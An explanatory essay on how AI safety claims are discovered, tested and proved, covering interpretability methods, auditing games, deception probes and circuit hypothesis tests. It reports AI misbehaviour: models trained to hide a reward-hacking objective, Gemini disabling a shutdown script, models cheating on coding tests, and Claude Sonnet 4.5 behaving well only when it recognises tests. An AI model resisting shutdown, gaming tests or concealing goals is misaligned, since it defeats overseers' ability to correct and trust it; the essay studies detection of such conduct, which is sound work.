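# Discovery and Verification of AI Safety Claims: What Exploration, Testing and Proof Can Each Establish

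## What it means to discover, test and prove a claim about a model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in reply. Developers choose a training procedure, which sets the model's billions of numerical weights, and these weights determine how it responds to any prompt. Because nobody specifies those responses in advance, anyone who wants to know whether the model is safe has to study it after training. This involves two tasks, discovery and verification. Discovery is an open-ended search in which people try prompts, or examine the network's internal workings, until they have an example of a failure or a hypothesis about how the model works. Verification is any procedure that aims to establish that a stated claim about the model holds. AI safety researchers disagree about how to divide their effort between the two.

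It makes sense to ask for a proof about a neural network, although most of what anyone knows about large models comes from experiment. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that a network is a mathematical function whose weights can all be inspected. Researchers can also repeat any experiment exactly and change any internal value at will, which physicists and biologists cannot do. But knowing all the weights does not amount to understanding what the network does, so people still study networks roughly as naturalists study animals, by observing, guessing and refuting the guesses.

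### One worry, three claims

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service assistant on a language model. The shop's hidden instructions to the model contain a 16-character access key for the order database, and the shop worries that the model will print the key to a customer. (Language models usually pick each next word fragment, or token, at random from a list of probabilities. Assume that the shop has the model always take the most probable token, so that each prompt has exactly one reply.)

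Write F(x) for "the reply to prompt x contains the key". The worry can then take three forms:

$$\exists x \in D: F(x) \qquad\quad \forall x \in D: \neg F(x) \qquad\quad \Pr_{x \sim P}[F(x)] < p$$

The existence claim is that some prompt causes the leak. The universal claim is that no prompt in the domain D causes it. The rate claim is that the leak rate on prompts from the distribution P is below p.

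One prompt that leaks the key is enough to prove that the model can leak it. Anyone can rerun the prompt and see the key appear, however the tester found it. But if a month of searching turns up no leak, the question remains open, because the tester may not have tried the right prompts.

The universal claim is the exact negation of the existence claim over the same domain, so a single leaking prompt refutes it as a counterexample. Establishing it requires covering every prompt in D. If the shop's website only lets customers send "Where is order N?" with a six-digit number, D holds one million prompts and a computer can run them all. If customers can type free text, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^94 different prompts of twenty tokens, and real prompts run much longer. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue more generally that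 exhaustive testing before deployment will often be infeasible because the space of inputs has so many dimensions. The remaining option is a proof, which argues from the weights and covers all of D at once.

Sampling is enough to test the rate claim. Suppose the shop draws 10,000 prompts at random from last month's conversations and the model leaks the key on three. The estimated rate is 0.03%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.006% to 0.09%, so the shop can reasonably claim a rate below 0.1% but not below 0.05%. Even a sample with no leaks would only put an upper bound on the rate. Sampling takes little compute and works on a model of any size, but the result holds only for P, which here is the distribution of last month's conversations. It guarantees nothing about prompts from people who have just read a forum post on how to extract keys from shop assistants. A low rate can also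 still mean many leaks. At ten million conversations a day, a rate of one in 10,000 means a thousand leaks daily.

### Specifications and verifiers

A proof needs an exact statement of the property, which computer scientists call a specification. The shop can easily specify that no reply to a prompt in D contains this 16-character string. But a reply with the key spelled backwards satisfies the specification and still reveals the key.

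In formal verification, a program takes the network, the specification and the domain and tries to prove that the network meets the specification everywhere in the domain, typically by computing bounds on the network's outputs over whole sets of inputs at a time. If it succeeds, it can produce a certificate, a record of the bounds that someone else can check. People judge verifiers by soundness, which means never declaring a false property true, and completeness, which means proving every true property given enough time and memory. Either is trivial to achieve alone, because a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "true" never misses a true property.

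Soundness matters most for safety because an unsound verifier can approve a model that leaks. Incompleteness is less serious, but people easily misread it. When a sound but incomplete verifier returns "unknown", the property may be true and the bounds too loose to prove it. A sound and complete verifier returns either a proof or a counterexample if it finishes in the time available.

### Tools for looking inside, and for attacking from outside

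Interpretability researchers study a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between prompt and reply. Most of their results take the form "the model does X by means of Y", which differs from the three forms above. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) review the main tools and say plainly what each can support.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. To build one for the shop's assistant, researchers would collect prompts, label each by whether the customer is trying to get the key, run the model, and train the classifier to predict the label from the activations. If it does well on new prompts, the activations carry information about the label, but this is a correlation, and the network may not use that information. Sharkey and colleagues therefore hold that researchers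 should use probes only to generate hypotheses about which components matter, and should then check those hypotheses by other means, such as intervening on the network. Probes are also limited as a discovery tool because they find only concepts that somebody already thought to label.

Patching is the usual intervention. Researchers run the model on "the capital of France is" but overwrite one component's activation with the value it took on "the capital of Italy is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the component carries something the answer depends on. Ablation is a special case in which they remove the activation or set it to a neutral value. The resulting claim is causal but narrow, because the swap tests only what differs between the two prompts, not what they share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Interventions can also push the model into states it does not reach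 on ordinary text, and its behaviour in those states may be unrepresentative.

Researchers can patch many components in turn, keep those that matter for one task and discard the rest. The remaining components form a circuit, a subgraph of the network's computation that researchers claim produces the behaviour. The main test of a circuit is its faithfulness, which is how closely its behaviour approximates that of the whole network. Miller and colleagues found in 2024, as the same review reports, that a model's performance varies a great deal between prompts within one task. A circuit can therefore approximate the network well on average but badly on individual prompts, so an average match doesn't support a claim about every prompt. A circuit could also produce the same outputs as the network by different steps, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate behavioural faithfulness (same outputs) from explanatory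 faithfulness (same intermediate activations, layer by layer).

Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units for this work. Researchers use replacement networks to look for better ones. A sparse autoencoder is a small two-layer network that learns to reproduce a layer's activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. A transcoder is similar but learns to predict the next layer's activations. Replacement networks are imperfect, sometimes badly so. When Gao and colleagues inserted an autoencoder with 16 million features into OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2024, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. A finding about the features is therefore primarily a finding about the replacement network, and it applies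 to the original model only to the extent that the replacement is accurate.

Red-teaming doesn't require any of these tools, though red-teamers can use them. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately search for prompts that make the model misbehave. A success immediately establishes the existence claim that such a prompt exists.

Mechanism claims still matter for safety, because people can use them to predict where models will fail. Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. They argue that ordinary reliability testing would not have led anyone to foresee this. Once researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and written text, the behaviour was easy to explain and predict. Testing CLIP on the labelled apple showed that the failure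 was real.

### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science have argued about the division between discovering a claim and testing it for most of a century. Hans Reichenbach coined the phrases "context of discovery" and "context of justification" in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). He wanted to separate the psychologist's subject from the philosopher's. Psychologists would study how a scientist actually came to think of something, while philosophers would study a cleaned-up version of the scientist's reasoning, which he called a rational reconstruction. Karl Popper had drawn a similar line four years earlier. He held that how a new idea occurs to someone is "irrelevant to the logical analysis of scientific knowledge", and that only the testing of the idea is open to such analysis.

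According to Aufrecht's *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts* (2018), Reichenbach's context of justification covers only writing a reconstruction of the original reasoning, which has to preserve any logical errors. Judging whether the reasoning is any good was a separate "critical task", outside both contexts. Most later writers use the terms more simply, with "discovery" meaning conceiving a theory and "justification" meaning assessing its support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* entry adds that the terms do not usually mean two successive stages. Sturm and Gigerenzer's version, which Aufrecht quotes, is probably the most useful here. It distinguishes asking how someone came to accept a claim from asking whether the claim is justified, and an answer to the first question is in principle not an answer to the second.

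### Why the data that suggested a hypothesis cannot also test it

Statisticians draw a closely related distinction, which they can quantify, between exploratory and confirmatory analysis. In exploratory analysis, a researcher looks through data without a fixed hypothesis. In confirmatory analysis, the researcher fixes a hypothesis and a test before seeing the data, so that the hypothesis can fail. John Tukey, who did most to make exploration respectable with his book *Exploratory Data Analysis* (1977), compared exploration to detective work and confirmation to a trial. Problems arise when researchers use the same data for both.

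Suppose a researcher has 100 prompts on which a model either told the truth or lied, and 100 candidate features inside the model. The features are pure noise, each on or off for each prompt by the toss of a fair coin. The researcher counts a match when a feature is on and the model lied, or when it is off and the model told the truth. Any given feature will match on about 50 prompts, but the researcher keeps the best of the 100, which will match on 62 or 63 on average.

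Suppose the best feature scores 63 out of 100. If the researcher had tested only that feature, this would look like strong evidence for a "lying feature", because a coin-flip feature scores 63 or more with probability 0.006. But with 100 coin-flip features, the chance that at least one scores that high is about 45%, or about 70% if the researcher would also have accepted a feature that switches *off* when the model lies. On 100 fresh prompts, the winning coin-flip feature will match on about 50.

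Real searches are far larger. With 16 million coin-flip features, as many as in the GPT-4 autoencoder, the best would typically match on about 76 of the 100 prompts. Real features are not independent coin flips, so the figure would differ, but the error would go in the same direction.

The two standard repairs are to test the chosen feature on new prompts that played no part in choosing it, and to keep the old prompts but use a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, the usual 5% threshold is divided by 100, so a feature has to match on at least 67 prompts. The second repair works only if the researcher knows how many candidates there were, which hardly anyone does after weeks of trying things out.

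Something like the coin-flip case happens in practice. Sharkey and colleagues cite work showing that people who look at the inputs that most strongly activate a direction in a network often find a plausible meaning, even if the direction was chosen arbitrarily. They also cite an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) on the language model BERT, in which human annotators gave the same directions very different meanings depending on which dataset the example texts came from. Sharkey and colleagues think interpretability researchers have commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions.

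This limits Popper's view that the origin of an idea is irrelevant to its assessment. Origin matters for statistical evidence, because nobody can judge how strong the evidence from a score of 63 is without knowing how many features the researcher tried and on which prompts. Popper is right about the other two kinds of evidence. A prompt that leaks the key does so even if a red-teamer picked it out of a million attempts, and a proof's validity doesn't depend on how its author found it. But the red-teamer's million attempts can't be used to estimate how often ordinary customers will see the key, because they weren't drawn from the distribution of ordinary customers' prompts.

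The table sets out what each method can establish when it succeeds, and the assumption most likely to fail.

| Method | Form of claim established | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Existence: this prompt causes the failure | Whoever judges the reply recognises a failure correctly |
| Exhaustive check | Universal, over a small domain D | D contains every input that matters |
| Formal verification | Universal, over D | The specification captures the harm, and the verifier is sound |
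| Random sampling | Rate below p on P, at a stated confidence | Inputs in use follow P |
| Probe | Correlation between activations and a labelled concept | The labels are right, and new inputs resemble the test inputs |
| Patching and ablation | Causal effect of a component on the tested prompts | The intervention leaves the network in a normal state |
| Circuit analysis | A subgraph reproduces a behaviour, usually on average | The task's prompts are representative |
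| Replacement network | Labelled features of a stand-in for part of the model | The copying error leaves out nothing relevant |
| Confirmatory test | A hypothesis passed a test that it could have failed | The test data had no part in forming the hypothesis |

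## The case for exploring real models first

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a network. Its most ambitious aim has been complete reverse engineering, which would explain everything the network does. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, has dropped that aim and explained why in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team now works on current models, accepts that it will understand them only in part, and picks problems that it thinks bear directly on whether artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people) turns out well. Most of this work is discovery, followed by a test to catch cases where the researchers have fooled themselves.

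### Proxy tasks and partial understanding

The team starts from a long-term goal, which it calls a North Star, such as stopping future models from acting differently when someone tests them. Nobody can measure progress on models that don't exist yet, so the team chooses a proxy task that it can measure today. Here the proxy task is to remove the difference from a current model that acts differently under test. A proxy task is good if succeeding at it would persuade the researchers that they were closer to the goal. For work that aims at understanding, testing a single prediction can be enough. Google DeepMind gives the example of a claim that one direction in a model's activations controls whether the model refuses harmful requests. If the claim is right, ablating that direction should make the model comply, which researchers can test.

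Researchers may also follow their curiosity, but only for a fixed period, ideally two weeks. They should then find a proxy task that validates what they think they have learned, or move on. Letting them choose this task after they have had the idea is a weakness, because a researcher who tries five tasks and reports only the one that worked has the same problem as the researcher who kept the best of 100 coin-flip features. The team worries more about people optimising too hard for a proxy. Its example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

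The team's experience with sparse autoencoders did a lot to change its mind. It spent much of 2024 on them, and for months it judged progress by how accurately an autoencoder reproduced a model's activations with few active features. The accuracy improved, but nobody could say how an error of a given size would affect anything they wanted to do. Proxy tasks were more informative. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few labelled features would hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders did reveal things nobody was looking for, such as features that track whether a model knows facts about the person or thing in the prompt. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, Nanda said that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but do worse than simpler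 methods once the researcher knows which concept to look for.

Several technical obstacles also made complete reverse engineering look remote. Networks represent more features than they have neurons by overlapping the features (superposition), and the overlap can extend across layers. The copying error in replacement networks shows no sign of going away. When researchers ablate one component, others often compensate, so the experiment doesn't clearly show what the component was doing. And a current system may write thousands of tokens, call tools and hold a long conversation, so the algorithm to be explained is far more complicated than one pass through a network.

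Others had reached similar conclusions. *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, a post from about a year earlier, complained that the most interesting circuit anyone had found in a language model was still the 2022 circuit for indirect object identification, the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The post also reported looking for a circuit behind refusals in Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and finding little of interest.

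Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarised the case for partial understanding: picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, should help people muddle through if other techniques fill the gaps. This is plausible for ordinary faults but less reassuring about a concealed objective, which could be in the part of the model that nobody has interpreted.

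### Gao's defence of full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares testing a model from outside to debugging software with print statements, where each experiment yields a few bits of information and the results can mislead. With a real debugger, programmers quickly discover assumptions they did not know they were making. Gao thinks looking inside a model would help in the same way with questions such as whether it is scheming, where different mechanisms could produce the same behaviour.

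His second argument is that AGI will probably look very different from current models, so safety methods that work now may stop working. Researchers have a chance of predicting when a method will fail only if they understand why it works.

Gao agrees with Nanda's team that a field needs measurable progress, but he would measure it by whether researchers can find circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Roughly, a circuit is necessary if the behaviour disappears when researchers ablate it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when they ablate everything else. The indirect-object circuit has more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 in total, and it leaves the network's other main type of layer unexplained. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity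 with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Their test was also slightly stricter, because they replaced every activation outside the circuit with its average over the whole pretraining distribution, while the earlier method averaged only over prompts for the task.

However, Gao's team got these circuits from new models trained to be easy to interpret, not from models already in use. Gao hopes to extend the technique to existing models, and he thinks better measures could eventually lead to a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. He says every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise. That leaves plenty of room to measure progress, but it also shows that full understanding is far away.

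A commenter on Gao's post argues that answering even one question about a model with certainty requires showing that no structure elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer. Partial exploration can't establish this, because it is a claim about the whole network. The commenter then asks what still separates the ambitious programme from the pragmatic one if researchers settle for less than certainty.

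*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), lists the two as separate orientations among six. The practical disagreement is probably narrower than the labels suggest. Nanda's team doesn't want ambitious work to stop, but it wants researchers to judge that work by its success on tasks. For the models companies are deploying now, the team has the better case because its methods already run on them. Gao's worry about methods that work for unknown reasons still applies to most of the successes described below.

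### Finding a planted objective

If researchers plant a fault in a model, they can check whether exploration finds it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring used during training. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

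The result is encouraging, but the auditors' materials made the game easier than a real audit might be. Nanda's team points out that the auditors had a dataset in which a small fraction of the training documents were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. A model with an accidental fault may have no such documents in its training data.

People also can't play the game again once they know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, from July 2025, describes three language-model agents that researchers can restart as often as they like. The first is an investigator with chat, interpretability and data-search tools. It solved the same game in only 13% of runs, partly because it fixated on early hypotheses, but pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised this to 42%. These figures may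 be too high, because Anthropic also used the game to develop the agent. The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for suspicious behaviour. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but someone has to read the many suspicious transcripts it produces.

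The open-ended agents have found unplanted behaviour too. Anthropic's third agent found several of the behaviours described in the system card published with the Claude 4 models. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source auditing tool, turns each short instruction describing a scenario into a conversation with the target model. With 111 such instructions, it elicited deception, subversion of oversight and cooperation with misuse across 14 frontier models.

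Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger test. They trained 14 hidden behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The behaviours ranged from constant flattery to a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each one by training on either conversations that displayed it or invented documents that described it, and combined each approach with two methods of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess matched the hidden behaviour.

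| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Many forced openings for the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Many samples in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Many passages of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

For the last three tools, an auxiliary model writes the varied inputs. When the agent had to write them itself, it did no better than with plain chat. Tools that read or change activations helped on some models but never matched the best prompting tools. The success rate also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the target. Averaged over tools, it was 51.3% on the easiest group of targets, trained on documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, trained on conversations and with the stronger training against confession. On the hardest group, no tool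 beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Two cases help explain why good tools often made little difference. One planted behaviour was scepticism towards specific AI regulations. In one version of that model, an agent with plain chat found it in one run of 16, while an agent with a sparse autoencoder found it in eight, because features about regulation led it to ask about AI policy. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis but hard to generate the right one.

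The first half of that conclusion is too optimistic. An agent in their setup gets full credit for one correct guess and no penalty for nine wrong ones, but an auditor of a real model has no answer key to show which guess is correct. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports a test in which an auditor without an answer key read transcripts from models with no planted behaviour. When the prompt forbade the model from denying that it had goals, the auditor correctly concluded "no hidden quirk" in only 8% of draws for the untrained Llama model and 18% for a control model trained on a benign teacher's outputs. It usually invented a goal of maximising user engagement. With two other prompts, the auditor did better on the untrained model but still found a non-existent quirk about half the time. The invented goals were vague enough to fit almost any model,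 so a human reviewer might discount them. Even so, an audit finding needs a further test before anyone acts on it.

### What a successful attack establishes

Red-teaming has an advantage here because a successful attack needs no further test to show that the failure exists. The attack doesn't show why the model failed, though, and the reason affects what developers should do.

Nanda's team met this problem when it studied a model that resisted shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned that the machine would shut down before the work was finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions included "please let us shut you down". This looks like self-preservation, but after reading the model's written reasoning, the researchers formed a more mundane hypothesis, that it was confused about which of two conflicting instructions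 took priority. They tested this by stating in the prompt that shutdown came before everything else, and Gemini then complied every time.

The attack had revealed a real failure, and a single change to the prompt was enough to test the explanation. But that result was for Gemini. When Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tried the same change on some of OpenAI's Codex models, the models still occasionally resisted.

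### Probes for deception

Auditing would be easier if auditors could read deception directly from a model's activations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried this in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). A linear probe scores a reply by taking a weighted sum of activations. They trained theirs on simple material, such as contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, then tested it on Llama 3.3 70B in more realistic settings, including one where the model concealed insider trading and another where it deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation.

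The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, depending on the dataset. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive reply gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat replies scored above it, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive replies.

These scores show that the activations carry information that separates the two kinds of reply on those datasets, and that a probe trained on simple cases can transfer to harder ones. They don't show how often an alarm would be right in use, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common deception is. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is deceptive. Out of 100,000 replies, the probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 11 would be genuine. Probes also need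 controls, because they may respond to something that accompanies deception in the test scenarios rather than to deception itself. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider such probes promising for monitoring but not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

### When the model recognises the test

All the behavioural methods above assume that a model acts in tests roughly as it acts in use. This assumption fails if the model can tell the two apart, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Google DeepMind describes a case in which Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, and the measured rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

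Anthropic's researchers dealt with this by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. According to Nanda, they took the activations on a prompt like "you're in a test" and subtracted those on a prompt like "you are talking to a real user", which gave a direction that roughly represents being in a test. When they reran the alignment tests while subtracting this direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. Sparse autoencoders, which had been worked on for years, gave no better direction than this single pair of prompts.

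Nanda's team thinks the obvious alternative, writing more realistic tests, will get harder, partly because models can recognise text written by another language model, which rules out most easy ways of producing test scenarios.

The steering result is good evidence that the 0% was misleading, but the 8% is a less certain estimate of how the model behaves when it suspects nothing. The direction might also carry something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could cause the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda's team raises this possibility but doubts that it explains the Sonnet result. It is still plausible, because when Sheshadri and colleagues steered their models towards honesty, the models often admitted to misalignment that they did not have. The 8% could also be too low, because the steering only partly suppressed the model's awareness, and the remaining awareness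 may have kept the rate down. Subtracting unrelated directions of the same size would help distinguish these explanations.

### What a search that finds nothing is worth

The standard objection to exploration is that it can find failures but can never show that there are none. Anthropic raises this objection about its own audits, asking how anyone could rule out serious problems that an audit missed.

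People who favour exploration reply that nobody can specify a failure that nobody has thought of, so discovery has to come before verification. For example, one AuditBench model was trained to give only positive feedback to users who said they were Anthropic researchers and to treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this through plain chat. But when the tools made the model write users' messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent went on to identify the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Few people would have thought to list this property as a requirement beforehand, but once someone knows about it, they can easily test for it by submitting the same work under different affiliations and comparing the feedback.

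The reply is right about that kind of failure but doesn't cover every kind. Researchers had predicted evaluation awareness for years before they saw much of it in practice, and a shop doesn't need to see a leak before specifying that its assistant must not print an access key. The reply also justifies only exploring first. Someone who has found a failure still has to establish how common it is, or that a repair removed it, and sampling or proof may do that better than more exploration.

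The objection is too strong in one respect, because a search that finds nothing is evidence of absence if it would probably have found something. Auditing games give an estimate of that probability. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 87% of hidden behaviours, as the best tool did on AuditBench's easiest models, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 12%. If it finds 22%, the average on the hardest models, the chance falls only to about 44%.

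False alarms complicate the calculation, as the engagement-maximising goals show, but choosing the detection rate is harder. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which of their training methods best matches the difficulty of auditing future frontier models. They also warn that narrow training like theirs changes a small, interpretable part of a model, so a fault that emerged gradually over ordinary training could be harder to find than any they planted.

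## The case for tests that could refute the finding

Many interpretability researchers argue that a finding, such as a suspicious feature or a circuit that seems to produce a behaviour, is only a hypothesis until it passes a test it could have failed. A statistical or causal experiment is enough, and a proof is not required. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include falsifiability in their definition of mechanistic interpretability.

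*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should treat interpretability claims as statistical estimates, state their uncertainty, and compare them with an alternative explanation of the data. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper exempts exploratory work from these requirements, but it doesn't accept success on a practical task as a substitute for testing, because a method can score well for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned.

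### Controls for probes

By 2019, several groups had found that probes could recover linguistic properties with high accuracy even from randomised word representations. A high score therefore didn't show that the network had learned anything about the property during training.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang responded in 2019 with control tasks. To check a probe for parts of speech, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, such as 7 for "dog" and 12 for "run", and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The network can't have learned labels invented afterwards, so any success on new sentences comes from the probe memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task the probe's selectivity. A probe that scored 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels would have a selectivity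 of only 5 points, and its 97% would be weak evidence about the network. In their tests of ELMo, an early language model, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on the second but much less selective.

A control task randomises the labels. Researchers can also randomise the network, by keeping its architecture, replacing its trained weights with random ones, and training the same probe on the result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a formal test. If T is the probe's accuracy on the trained network and T₁ to T_B are the accuracies on B random copies, the p-value is

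$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

With 100 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Even 20 copies are enough to get below 0.05.

The paper applies the test to BERT, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews that a probe had to classify as positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the 100 random copies. Random weights still pass on some information about which words are in a sentence, and a word like "awful" is often enough to classify it. The trained model's advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, so a larger experiment might find a real difference. On a second task, predicting parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

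The other layers can still contain information about parts of speech, since much of it is already present in the word representations that enter the network. The control only tests whether training added to what a random network preserves. The same control would be useful for the deception probes. If a probe separated honest from deceptive transcripts almost as well on a randomised network, the wording of the transcripts would probably explain most of its success.

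Other methods need such controls too. The paper cites work that used sparse autoencoders to find apparently interpretable features in randomly initialised language models, and work that used causal methods to match algorithms to random networks.

### Causal scrubbing

Even a probe that passes all these controls establishes only a correlation. Circuit claims are causal, so they need a causal test. Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, proposed one called causal scrubbing in 2022.

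Suppose researchers think that a model classifies reviews only by whether they contain the word "excellent", and that one attention head passes this information on. They first write the hypothesis as a small diagram of steps and match each step to a component of the network. They then run the model on a review and replace some of its activations with activations from other reviews. The attention head gets its activation from a randomly chosen review that contains "excellent" if the original does and lacks it if the original doesn't. Every component that is irrelevant under the hypothesis gets its activation from any review. For a longer chain of steps, they work backwards from the output and repeat the replacement at each step.

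If the hypothesis is right, none of these swaps should matter. The researchers measure how much they do matter by comparing the model's average error after scrubbing with its original error and with a baseline in which its answers come from unrelated reviews:

$$\text{fraction recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

If the original error is 0.2, the baseline error is 1.0 and the scrubbed error is 0.4, the hypothesis recovers 75% of the performance. The missing 25% means that something the researchers called irrelevant was relevant, or that the head carries more information than whether one word is present.

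Causal scrubbing is stricter than ordinary ablation because it also tests what a component is supposed to represent. But a hypothesis that claims very little is hard to refute. For example, the hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters allows no swaps, so it scores 100%. Errors in different parts of a hypothesis can also cancel out on average. It is also unclear what score should count as passing, since 75% could be impressive for a complicated behaviour but poor for a simple one.

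### Three ways for a circuit to fail

Statistical tests do have a pass mark. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) describes an ideal circuit as one that does the task as well as the whole model, contains everything the model uses for the task, and has no superfluous parts. The paper gives a test for each property, with a null hypothesis that researchers reject only if the data would be very unlikely if it were true.

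For the equivalence test, they run the circuit and the whole model on the same prompts and score both. Let Δ be the circuit's score minus the model's. The null hypothesis is that each is about equally likely to beat the other:

$$H_0:\ \left|\Pr(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < \epsilon$$

They set ε to 0.1, so the circuit may win on anything between 40% and 60% of prompts.

For the independence test, the researchers remove the circuit from the model and run what is left. If the circuit alone performed the task, the remainder's scores should be unrelated to the whole model's, so the null hypothesis is that the two sets of scores are statistically independent. The researchers compute a measure of dependence that also detects non-linear relationships, then shuffle the model's scores many times to see how often chance alone produces dependence as strong.

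The minimality test examines the circuit's edges, which are the connections between its components. The researchers remove an edge and measure the average change in the circuit's score, δ. To learn how much change a useless edge would cause, they add a random path to the circuit, assume that it does nothing for the task, and remove one of its edges. The null hypothesis is that the circuit's own edge matters more than at least 90% of these random ones:

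$$H_0:\ \Pr\left(\delta_{\text{circuit edge}} > \delta_{\text{random edge}}\right) > 0.9$$

If the data reject this for even one edge, the circuit fails. The researchers correct for the number of edges tested, as with the 100 coin-flip features.

In all three tests the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes when the data do *not* reject it. (The caption of the paper's results table has this the wrong way round, but its text and appendix are clear.)

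Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. Two were hard-coded by a compiler that turns a short program into a network's weights, so the correct circuit was known. One program reverses a sequence, and the other computes the proportion of tokens in a sequence that are the letter x. Earlier researchers had discovered the other four circuits, including the indirect-object circuit, in trained models. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

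| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded, reversal | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Hard-coded, proportion | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass in the main text, fail in the appendix |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

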